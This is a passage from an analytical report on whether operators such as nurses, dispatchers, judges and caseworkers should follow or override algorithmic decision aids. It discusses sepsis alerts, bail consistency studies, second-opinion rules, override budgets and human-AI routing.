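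An advocate of mandates can also make the case without calling the system an authority. People rely on a thermometer over their own sense of whether a child has a fever, without thinking that the thermometer understands fevers. Bishop and Trout argue similarly when critics complain that nobody can explain why the formulas work so well. They reply that the formula is "a mystery with a better track record" than expert judgement, which is just as mysterious.

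I find no flaw in this as an answer about what to believe.

The nurse's obligation to act on a sepsis alert comes from the hospital, not from the model. The hospital has decided to rely on the model and has told its staff to do the same. Pozzi and colleagues object that a clinician has to be able to give a patient the reasons for a treatment, and bears a responsibility that the system cannot share. The hospital can give the reason that patients fare better on average when staff follow the alert, but a patient who asks why she in particular received the treatment may not find that enough.

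### Why a hospital may forbid an override that a nurse should make

In the earlier example, operator and system disagreed in 200 cases. If a hospital's nurses override the system in 40 of them and are right in 16, their overrides prevent 16 errors and cause 24, so a ban would reduce errors by eight. Yet in some of the 16 cases, the nurse had conclusive evidence that the alert was wrong. The hospital has good reason to forbid overrides even though that nurse has good reason to disobey. This conflict arises because the hospital has to choose one policy for all its nurses, while each nurse decides about one patient. Frederick Schauer described it in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) as an asymmetry of authority, and Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin call it "the gap" in *The Rule of Rules* (2001).

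A nurse who knows these figures has some reason to obey even when she judges for herself. If she has only a strong feeling that the alert is wrong, she knows that nurses with the same feeling are right only 16 times in 40. The conflict remains for a nurse whose evidence really is better than her colleagues', and the hospital cannot identify her in advance.

The hospital can threaten to discipline anyone who overrides, which gives even this nurse a reason to comply. But she must then either harm her patient to protect her job or be punished for doing the right thing. If the hospital instead excuses overrides that turn out well, nurses who feel sure will expect to be excused, and many of the 24 harmful overrides will return. Bishop and Trout see a similar problem within a single person. They consider even a justified departure from a formula risky, because the person may lose the habit of following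 it, and they urge that person to return to the formula next time.

They also suggest building proven exceptions into the formula, provided it stays simple enough to use. If a hospital exempted dialysis patients from its fluid protocol, a nurse in Hart's position would no longer have to choose between the rule and the patient. This narrows the gap only for exceptions that somebody has already noticed.

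### Consistency between operators

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein also argue in *Noise* (2021) that rules and formulas reduce "noise", which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, as when two judges give very different sentences for the same crime. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, so requiring operators to follow it would remove this variation. The argument is about fairness as well as accuracy, since a person's treatment should not depend on who is on duty.

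Bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, show how large the variation can be. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 cases in which one of 21 magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. Across similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome about 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

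The 55% figure is hard to interpret. Magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5% of all cases, and two magistrates granting them at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. So either the matched cases differed from the rest, or some magistrates were far more lenient than others. The matched cases were also similar only in the facts the court had recorded.

Those records left out a good deal. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings did not fit any of the simple models that best described that magistrate's decisions. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings, and every one involved a data error, charges outside the county or some detail that the data lacked. These look like broken legs, and they seem to be more common than Meehl's "very, very seldom" suggests. The study did not test whether the magistrates' rulings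 in these cases led to better results, and it does not recommend replacing magistrates with algorithms.

Consistency may also explain part of the formulas' success. In a 1970 study that Bishop and Trout recount, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from a personality test whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more reliable than the psychologist it was modelled on. Since each formula captured only that psychologist's own habits of judgement, the natural explanation is that it applied them more consistently. Bishop and Trout reject this explanation because Dawes and Corrigan later found that formulas with random weights also beat the experts, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. But if the weights matter so little, poor weighting cannot explain why the experts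 did worse, and inconsistent judgement remains a plausible cause.

In the 64 studies where the two methods tied on accuracy, consistency would be a reason to prefer the formula. It is a poor reason to prefer a less accurate formula, since a court that refused bail to everyone would be perfectly consistent. A shared system also repeats its mistakes. If a model fails to recognise cardiac arrests when callers speak little Danish, it will fail on every shift, whereas a different dispatcher may speak the caller's language.

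## The case for leaving the last word with the operator

The opposing view is that operators should take a system's output seriously but decide for themselves what to do, and answer for the result. Most official guidance on medical AI supports some version of this. Pozzi and colleagues cite the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for a person to be able to override the system. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such documents rarely specify when to override it, so someone who simply dislikes algorithms is free to overrule a reliable one.

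Advocates make four main arguments: the operator has information that the system lacks, the decision involves values that accuracy does not measure, the operator owes reasons to the person affected, and forcing a professional to act against her considered judgement wrongs her. Each argument may support a right to override or only a better system, which would give the operator less reason to want that right.

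### Information that never reaches the system

A decision aid works from data that somebody has entered or a sensor has recorded. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, because medical records leave out details such as how a patient walks or answers questions. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) similarly argues that if something was never measured for the training data, the system cannot take it into account.

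UC Davis Health ran into this problem with the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert there, told Scientific American that managers had promised early detection of bleeding in the brain. The sensor measured none of the early signs, which are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed the sickest patients much sooner than the sensor did. The hospital said only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

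The best reply is that extra information helps only if people use it well, and much of the research on clinical prediction suggests that they often don't. The system may also have information that the operator lacks. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where a computerised safety system stopped a rollercoaster because an empty carriage was stuck on the track. The engineers had not noticed the carriage, and staff overrode the system. Five people were seriously injured.

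Developers can also add missing inputs or build a more accurate model. The American Medical Association describes a newer sepsis system, TREWS. When a clinician confirmed its alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner than it did for other patients with alerts. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed the more obvious cases faster. The result supports having clinicians check a good alert, but it doesn't show what would happen if they had to obey it.

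A system with more inputs can also be harder to override well. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence a system processes, the less a physician can tell how much weight it gave to each. A nurse knows that an alert based only on blood pressure and temperature doesn't take into account the catheter in front of her. But if the alert uses the whole medical record, it may already include the catheter, and she would count it twice by adjusting for it.

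### The refused fluids

Adam Hart disputed the treatment, not the prediction, when he refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient in Nevada. His refusal is therefore a less clear example of an operator with better information than it seems. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. The hospital's protocol turned the alert into an order for fluids. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper from the British research project Shared CAIRE, warn hospitals against this arrangement. If a hospital links a diagnostic system directly to a protocol that mandates treatment, the system in effect recommends that treatment, even if nobody designed it to.

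Accounts of what happened next differ. Scientific American reported that the physician ordered dopamine instead of fluids. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the South Florida Times, said the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead of the large dose the protocol required. If the AP is right, the dispute was about how much fluid to give and how fast.

Exempting dialysis patients from the protocol would have been enough in this case, but it would not help with a broken-leg case that nobody has listed as an exception. Hart did not have the last word, because after he refused, a physician who happened to overhear chose the treatment. His case is good evidence for a right to stop and get a quick decision from someone with authority to change the order, but weaker evidence that a nurse should choose the treatment alone. One refusal that apparently went well also does not show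 how often refusals go well.

### Choices that depend on the patient's values

Pozzi and colleagues' example of the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung raises a different problem. An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr Parker, prefers monitoring. Untreated clots in the lung can kill up to 30% of patients, but very small ones may not need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily. Both options are cautious, since blood thinners guard against the clot and monitoring avoids the risk of bleeding.

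Accuracy can't settle this, as some invented figures show. Suppose the full dose cuts the chance of a dangerous clot from 4% to 1% and raises the chance of a serious bleed from 2% to 7%. Among 100 such patients, it prevents three clots and causes five bleeds. The full dose is better only for a patient who thinks a dangerous clot is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a serious bleed. PE-TER and Dr Parker could therefore give the same four percentages but different recommendations.

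Doctors who tried a mock AI tool in the Shared CAIRE project made the same complaint. One obstetrician said its recommendation took no account of a woman's traumatic previous birth. A diabetes doctor doubted that anyone could enter a patient's anxiety as data, since it matters how anxious the patient is and why.

One reply is that these values belong to the patient, so the argument gives the last word to the patient, not the physician. A physician who withholds blood thinners because she herself dreads bleeding leaves out the patient's values just as much as PE-TER does. A system could also use patients' own weighing of the risks as an input, or present the risks without recommending anything. Lawton and colleagues favour the second design, at least until the law on faulty AI products changes, and the doctors they interviewed generally preferred it.

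With that design, there would be no recommended treatment to override. Dr Parker could be required to accept PE-TER's estimate of the clot risk if it were known to be better than hers, and she and the patient would still decide what to do about it. Pozzi and colleagues assume only that PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians, so their case gives little reason to impose that requirement. But the point about values would hold even if PE-TER were far better at prediction, because a rule requiring Dr Parker to recommend the full dose would interfere with the patient's choice as well as her own. The case therefore supports a right to depart from a recommended treatment on the patient's behalf, but not a right to ignore a good prediction.

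Pozzi and colleagues don't conclude that physicians should simply overrule the system. They also reject a proposal by Kempt and Nagel (2022) to call in a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the system, because a clot in the lung may need prompt treatment and the second physician might suggest yet another option. Instead, they would have Dr Parker treat the disagreement as a reason to think again. She might then settle on a short course of blood thinners. In their view this would not be overruling PE-TER, because its output had changed her mind. But she can choose the short course only if she is free to reject the full dose, so their proposal depends on her having the last word.

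### Reasons owed to the person affected

When a patient has to consent to a treatment, her physician owes her reasons that apply to her in particular. Funer and Wiesing argue that an opaque system can leave the physician with little to tell her except how well the system performs on average.

Funer and Wiesing also supply much of the best reply. Medicine already uses treatments that trials have shown to work, even when nobody fully understands how. They say the patient's benefit is what matters ethically, whatever the medical reason for it. Explanations can help a physician notice that a recommendation does not fit a particular patient, but she doesn't need a full account of every output.

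Letting the operator decide does not guarantee that the patient hears the real reasons, either. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes research by Madeleine Clare Elish on staff who made up their own explanations for a sepsis alert that gave no reasons. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched the record for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. A patient who asked either of them about an alert might have received a confident but mistaken answer.

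This argument mostly supports a better system that lists the findings behind an alert so that the operator can pass them on. A clinician who has to carry out a treatment she thinks is wrong would still face some difficulty. She can present it as her own advice, which would be dishonest, or tell the patient that hospital policy requires it and that she disagrees. The second option lets the patient refuse, but it doesn't help someone who is unconscious. In the Shared CAIRE consultations, patients rarely had the chance to ask about the tool. Doctors did not mention an AI in 41 of the 53 consultations, although that count seems to include some that had no AI.

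### Courts and child protection

Some people think courts and child protection agencies need a human to decide even where a formula predicts better. Under the Montreal Declaration (2018), a set of AI principles that Pozzi and colleagues quote, a human should make the final decision whenever it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation. This applies only "where time and circumstance permit", so it may not cover a dispatcher with seconds to act.

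A risk score estimates what an offender will do next from the records of similar people, but a judge must also decide what punishment he deserves for what he has already done. A judge who was certain that a murderer would never kill again would still have to make that decision. The defendant also has a right to be heard, which means little if nothing he says can change the outcome. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with a secret formula, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

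In child protection, a decision aid may predict what officials will do rather than the more important matter of whether a parent will hurt the child. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, has used a tool that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years of a report to the county. Removal is also a serious harm, so a caseworker has to ask whether help at home would be enough. And a parent can respond to an accusation about her own conduct, but not to the fact that families with similar records often lost their children.

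These are good reasons for a person to decide on the sentence or the removal, but weaker reasons for letting her replace a formula's estimate of risk with her own. American bail decisions depend largely on whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, and poor predictions do the same kind of harm there as in parole decisions. A court could require judges to accept a well-tested risk estimate unless the defendant shows that it rests on a mistake, but still let them decide what to do with it.

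### Acting against one's own judgement

The fourth argument is that requiring operators to follow a decision aid can treat them as instruments. On this view, a hospital does this when it makes a nurse give an injection she thinks is dangerous, even if its rule is right on average. The International Code of Medical Ethics, which Funer and Wiesing quote, requires physicians to take responsibility for their medical decisions and not to alter sound professional judgements in response to instructions "contrary to medical considerations".

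Funer and Wiesing reply by separating two kinds of autonomy. As a person, a physician may refuse to take part in something that violates her conscience, such as an abortion, and refer the patient elsewhere. They think AI leaves this freedom unchanged. Her professional autonomy, however, exists only to serve the patient. If something else serves patients better, a hospital may limit that autonomy, and she has no right to ignore a system that demonstrably improves decisions. But they think she may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation when she has arguments that it is not the best for this patient. Given the limits of current systems, they conclude that physicians still need this discretion.

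I think this reply succeeds against a general professional right to override, but it is compatible with a narrower right to refuse. A hospital can excuse a nurse from giving a treatment she believes is dangerous and ask a colleague to do it, though in an emergency no colleague may be available. Excusing her protects her from acting against her judgement without letting her decide what happens to the patient.

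The Shared CAIRE project gives some idea of what it is like to disagree with a system. Lawton and colleagues had 21 doctors in diabetes care and obstetrics hold consultations with actors who played the patients. The AI tool looked real, but the researchers had written its outputs in advance. Each doctor saw three patients, using different versions of the tool or no tool. Depending on the case, the tool's recommendation followed clinical guidelines, contradicted them or oversimplified the problem.

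Several doctors who disagreed with the tool began to doubt themselves. It recommended a vaginal birth for a woman with a vertical scar from an earlier caesarean, a recognised reason to avoid one. Her doctor knew this but kept wondering, "am I barking up the wrong tree?" Another doctor still thought the tool was wrong but felt guilty, as if it had exposed a gap in their knowledge. Doctors seem to expect disagreeing with a tool to be easier than this. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, cited by Lawton and colleagues, 54% felt confident about ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with.

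However, a system can still be right when its user feels pressured by it. One diabetes doctor felt slight pressure to start a patient on insulin and would otherwise have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. The tool's advice in that case agreed with clinical guidelines, so the pressure may have led to better care. A second doctor was "bewildered" by the advice in the same case.

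Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for following a recommendation the clinician thinks is second-best, perhaps to avoid blame. They want hospitals to tell clinicians explicitly that nobody expects them to defer. Their interviews are good evidence that doctors can feel pressure to defer even without a rule. The researchers do not report how often the tool led a doctor to abandon a correct decision. Outside clinicians who read transcripts agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but the white paper does not separate cases where the tool was right from cases where it was wrong.

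### What nurses' unions claim and what hospitals answer

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has made the right to exercise professional judgement a central demand and included it in its "bill of rights" on AI. The union also wants employers and developers to prove that a system is safe before hospitals use it. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union accepts that AI could help nurses but has opposed its current uses earlier and more forcefully than most American unions have.

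The union surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need. Of those, 69% said the software's estimates did not match their own. Among respondents whose hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their judgement. Among those whose hospitals used devices that recorded images and sounds to assess conditions such as pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the result.

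These figures come from about 1% of the union's members, based on the membership of 225,000 reported in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. The union's press release gives no response rate or sampling method, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to reply. When a nurse and the software disagree, the mismatch does not show which was right, and nurses have an interest in higher estimates because these bring more staff. Nurses who cannot edit a score also do not necessarily have to act on it. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, blurs this distinction by reporting that 29% could not override the system, and it does not mention that the figure covers only hospitals with certain devices.

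Other surveys suggest that nurses' views are more mixed. McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery* reports a survey in which 64% of nurses wanted more AI tools in their work. McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* reports an American Nurses Foundation survey in which 38% thought AI "very risky" for diagnosis and clinical decision support, but only 18% thought so for improving productivity. Nurses can consistently want software to reduce their paperwork while objecting to being overruled by it.

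Hospitals generally answer that nurses already have the last word. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at one of its hospitals, estimates that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false, and says that policy requires staff to evaluate each one. Both can be right, because staff who must check every alert can still decide how to treat the patient. But the checking takes time, and Mitchell told Hwang that following up false alerts could take him close to an hour.

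The staffing part of this dispute would continue even if every nurse could override every alert. The union argues that hospitals use software to justify having fewer nurses. At Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, nurses objected to a new system for estimating patients' needs because they could not see how it classified people. They demanded to bargain and prepared to picket. Management then issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on how many hours of nursing a patient needed. Allysha Shin, a nurse there, told Hwang that it was now up to the nurses to enforce the memo.

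## The case for conditional rules on when to follow and when to override

The memo at Keck gave nurses the final decision in every case, whereas a blanket mandate would never let them override the algorithm. Several writers reject both approaches and propose rules that let operators override it only in certain cases. Any such rule has to specify who decides whether a case is an exception, and every option takes time, requires staff or reduces accuracy.

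### Calling in a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. The physician makes her own diagnosis before the system assesses the same evidence. She goes ahead if the two conclusions match, but must get a second opinion from another physician if they conflict.

Two physicians who disagree can explain how they weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other. Kempt and Nagel argue that a physician cannot settle a disagreement with a diagnostic system this way, because it does not respond to her reasons, but that she cannot responsibly ignore it either. They compare her to a physician whose trusted colleague disagrees with her and then dies before they can talk. They think she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record, because he can no longer answer for it. Their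 conclusion is less convincing if she knows that he was right in three-quarters of their past disagreements. She could then adopt his diagnosis and answer for her decision to rely on him.

The rule works only if the physician makes her own diagnosis before she sees the system's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a post about their paper, Kempt and Nagel concede that she might look at the system's diagnosis first and fit her own to it. One remedy they suggest is software that responds only to a diagnosis she has already made.

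In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the physician is right in 800, the system is right in 900, and they disagree in 200. The rule would require a second physician's opinion only in those 200. German breast cancer screening already requires a second physician to check the first one's diagnosis. A service like that would need 800 fewer second opinions under the rule, while one that uses a single physician per case would need 200 more. Always following the system would give the right answer in 150 of the 200 disputed cases, so the second physician has to be right in more than 150 to improve on that. A physician who is right 80% of the time overall may fall short, because disputed cases are probably harder than average.

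Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the speed of automated diagnosis and does little to help places with too few doctors. Where there is no doctor at all, they would let laypeople use a suitable system alone, because the need for medical care outweighs the concern about who is responsible for a misdiagnosis.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. The physician does not know why the system reached the same diagnosis, and both may be wrong. In the example, both are wrong in 50 of the 800 cases of agreement, and the rule catches none of these errors. Jongsma and Sand conclude that consistency would require another physician in every case, which would eliminate the savings and might be a good reason to reject the rule. But the physician is wrong in about 6% of the cases where the system agrees with her and 75% of those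 where it disagrees. A hospital with few physicians to spare has good reason to assign them to the disputed cases.

### Sorting disagreements by kind

Jongsma and Sand later joined Giorgia Pozzi in rejecting the second-opinion rule for treatment decisions. They object that the rule causes delay and that the second physician has her own limits and biases. Even if the two physicians come to agree with each other, their disagreement with the system remains. Pozzi and colleagues suggest asking what the disagreement is about before deciding how to deal with it.

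A physician's judgement may differ from a decision aid's recommendation because they draw on different evidence. The imaginary system PE-TER might work mainly from the scan, while Dr Parker can also see how much the patient is suffering. She could then look for more evidence or repeat a test. They may also give the same evidence different weight, as when both take account of an earlier bleed but one treats it as more serious. Or the disagreement may be about values, such as how the patient feels about the risks of each treatment. There are more than two ways to resolve these disagreements, since a physician can revise her view of how advanced a disease is, change a dose, postpone treatment or refer the patient to a specialist.

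Pozzi and colleagues think a standard protocol for all disagreements would be a mistake, and they do not turn their distinctions into a procedure. But a hospital still has to give its staff guidance, and it could base that guidance on these distinctions. Staff could override when they know a relevant fact that the system lacked, ask a senior colleague when they weigh the same facts differently, and let the patient choose when the dispute is about values.

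Such a procedure would have two weaknesses. The physician has to know what evidence the system used, and often she will not. She also classifies the dispute herself, so if she wants to override, she may choose whichever category gives her the most freedom.

### Overrides that need a reason or permission

Another design lets the operator override but makes her justify it. Pozzi and colleagues report that Bjerring and Busch hold a version of this view, accepting that a practitioner's know-how can sometimes excuse her from following a superior system but expecting her to show why. A hospital's software can require a reason before it accepts an override, so that the operator has to consider whether she is acting on a fact or only a feeling. The hospital also gets a record of exceptions. If ten nurses type "dialysis patient" within a month, the hospital can tell that its fluid protocol needs changing.

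Staff must write an explanation to override an alert but can follow it with one click, so a tired nurse may follow an alert she doubts, or type "clinical judgement" every time she overrides one. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the alerts that staff follow, which would fit Jongsma and Sand's view that agreement needs justifying. Somebody would have to read the reasons, because staff would soon notice if any answer was accepted.

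Requiring a superior's permission to override adds a check on the operator's reason. In the earlier hospital example, nurses override the system 40 times and are right in 16. If a supervisor approves 14 of the 16 correct overrides and 8 of the 24 mistaken ones, the approved overrides prevent 14 errors and cause 8. The benefit depends entirely on her ability to tell good overrides from bad ones, because the requirement only adds delay if she approves everything and amounts to a ban if she refuses everything.

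A supervisor who hears a short summary over the phone may know less about the patient than the nurse does. The supervisor also has to be available. Adam Hart got a quick decision about the dialysis patient only because a physician happened to overhear the argument.

The European Union's AI Act may leave room for this design. In the passage Pozzi and colleagues quote, people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output "in any particular situation". The overseer need not be the bedside nurse, so an employer could perhaps comply by giving this power to her supervisor.

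### A limited budget of overrides

An employer could also limit how many overrides each operator gets. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how an operator should use such an allowance. In its main example, a caseworker must give one place to one of two homeless households. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need, but the other household might benefit more from it. The caseworker can override the rule up to K times in T decisions.

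Using an override now means not having it later. Let B(t, k) be the greatest total benefit she can expect with t decisions and k overrides left, and let Δ be the gain from overriding in the present case. She should override when

Δ ≥ B(t − 1, k) − B(t − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of saving the override. Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. In half of all cases an override gains nothing, and in the other half it is equally likely to gain 2, 6 or 10 points. A saved override is worth 3 points on average (half of the average gain of 6), so on the first decision she should override for a gain of 6 or 10 but not 2.

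If every gain were ten times as large, this threshold would also be ten times as high, and she would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of decisions and overrides, given a broad family of distributions. Her behaviour changes with how the gains are spread. If most are small but a few are enormous, she should save her overrides for those few. She should use them early and routinely if the gains are similar in size, because waiting then brings little benefit.

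The researchers compared the model with records of homeless placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used their own judgement rather than a formula, so the researchers inferred a default rule by fitting a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction. When the tree predicted transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send the household to an emergency shelter if more people had recently left transitional housing. An increase of one standard deviation in the week's departures, about 4.4, went with 19% lower odds of such an override. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, although the households waiting after a weekend may have been different.

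These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their exceptions, although nobody had set them a limit. Some of the apparent overrides may also be ordinary decisions that the tree failed to capture. The study therefore can't show whether an employer would improve decisions by limiting overrides.

The model also gives no reason to limit overrides. It assumes the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would gain, so allowing more of them can never do harm. A limit makes sense if overrides use up something scarce, such as housing, or if the limit leads operators to drop their worst overrides. If the hospital's nurses could override only 10 times instead of 40 and were right in 8 of those 10, they would prevent 8 errors and cause 2. If they chose no better than before, they would be right in 4 and wrong in 6, and banning overrides would still be better.

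A budget for overrides also treats similar people differently. A dialysis patient who arrives after the nurse has used her last override would get the fluids, while an identical patient who arrived the day before would not. This may be tolerable when caseworkers hand out places that will run out anyway, but it is hard to defend when the override protects a patient from harm.

### Sending each case to the system or to the person

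Employers can avoid many disputes by deciding in advance which cases go to the system and which to a person. In one family of methods, which computer scientists call "learning to defer", software learns when to pass a case to a human. So far this report has used "deference" to mean people following the system, but here the system defers to the person.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a simple rule for yes-or-no questions. Let x be the system's probability that the answer is yes. If its probabilities are accurate, following the more likely answer is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who has seen x answers correctly. The person should decide if

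V(x) ≥ max{x, 1 − x},

and otherwise the system should.

They estimated V(x) by asking 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false, while showing them the AI model GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, following it would be right half the time, but people were right 62% of the time, so the person should decide. When it gave 0.24, calling the statement false was right 76% of the time and people were right about 73% of the time, so the system should decide. Under the rule, people decided statements with probabilities between 0.33 and 0.69, and the system decided the rest.

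| Who decides | Predicted share correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 67.3% |
| The system, in every case | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability, in every case | 73.5% |
| Routing, where people do not see the probability | 74.8% |
| Routing, where people see it | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested a simplified display and all of these designs except full automation. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. When people received only the uncertain cases, showing them the probability made almost no difference. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz similarly favoured assigning cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

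The advantage of routing shrinks as systems improve. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the newer model, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the system decide everything. Their participants were members of the public judging statements from Wikipedia, so the estimate may not apply to nurses who can examine a patient.

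Routing also takes the person out of the cases where the system is confident, so nobody is there to notice if it has missed a fact such as a patient's dialysis catheter. V(x) can't pick out that one patient because it is an average over all cases with the same x.

The rule also needs a confidence score that separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong, and many systems lack one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routed questions between people and the model GPT-5-mini by how confident each was. The model alone was right in 68.9% of cases and the combination in 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong in 8.9% of cases, so perfect routing could have gained nearly nine points, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied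 a quiz that paired 23 human experts with 16 AI agents. When the experts and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence predicted whether it was right little better than chance. An employer should therefore test the confidence score on cases where people and the system disagree before making a rule depend on it.

An employer without a reliable score could use the type of case to decide when operators must follow the model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explores this approach in content moderation, where people identify in advance the kinds of post on which they can trust the model. An emergency call centre could likewise drop the requirement for calls in languages missing from the model's training data.

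### What the choice of rule depends on

Some decisions are too urgent for a rule that requires consultation. If each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, a three-minute consultation about a cardiac arrest alert could reduce the patient's chance of survival by more than a quarter. A dispatcher needs a rule she can apply alone, and her supervisors can review the decision afterwards.

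It also matters whether the operator can undo the action. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, so she can follow the alert first and correct a mistake later. A nurse cannot easily take back a large volume of fluid, which is a reason to pause before giving it. Waiting can also do permanent harm, so the rule has to account for what happens to the patient during the delay.

The earlier comparisons of missed cases with needless actions can be put as a general condition. Let p be the share of disputed alerts that are true, m the harm of a missed case and n the harm of a needless action. Following disputed alerts does less harm than ignoring them if

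m / n > (1 − p) / p.

An employer has to use the figure for disputed alerts, not for all alerts. In Copenhagen, this raises the required ratio from about 4.6 to about 28.

Information that only the operator has can lower p in a particular case. If the system reports its uncertainty accurately, the duty to follow it can be limited to cases above a stated probability. The table applies these conditions to three jobs, and the last row lists a suggested rule for each.

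| | Dispatcher with a cardiac arrest alert | Nurse told to give fluids after a sepsis alert | Caseworker with a priority score for housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes | Often hours or days |
| Can she undo the action? | Mostly | Only in part | Not easily, once a household has moved in |
| Worse error | Missing an arrest | Depends on the patient | Depends on the households |
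| Private information | The caller's tone and background sounds | What she sees at the bedside | What the household tells her |
| Reported uncertainty | An alert above a set probability | A flag, in Hart's account | Depends on the tool |
| Suitable rule | Act on the alert unless the patient is clearly awake and talking; remain free to act without one | Take blood at once, but hold the fluids for a quick decision by a physician if she names a danger | Override with a written reason, which a colleague reviews |

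The employer should work through these conditions in advance, because a dispatcher cannot weigh five of them during a call. The wording of the exception determines how much freedom she has. "Unless the patient is clearly awake and talking" leaves her little to interpret, and a supervisor can check from the recording whether it applied. "Unless clinically inappropriate" would let her override the aid whenever she disagreed with it.

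## How well operators choose when to follow and when to override

A rule that lets operators override a decision aid in some cases is useful only if they can recognise those cases. They can err by overriding a correct output or by accepting a wrong one. An operator who never overrides avoids the first error but makes the second whenever the aid is wrong, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of judgement. Researchers also need to know which overrides were right, and most workplaces don't keep records that show this.

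### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge jails him anyway. The override was right if he would have skipped his court date and wrong if he would have turned up, but researchers cannot observe which, because a man in jail has no chance to skip court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in the courts, call this the selective label problem. Researchers cannot assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed him for something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness. In that case, he was probably more dangerous than they were.

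Firms don't find out how the applicants they reject would have performed. Similarly, when a patient recovers after being treated in response to a sepsis alert, the nurse can't be sure that the patient needed the treatment.

A decision may also serve an aim that the researchers did not measure, which the review calls the omitted payoff problem. Judges in Virginia, for example, tended to sentence young offenders leniently despite their high risk scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment because of his age, in which case it would be a mistake to treat her decision as a bad prediction.

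### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tracked how long workers stayed at 15 firms that recruited for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their 445 hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire anyone. Turnover was costly because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training. Workers hired after a location introduced the questionnaire stayed about 25% longer.

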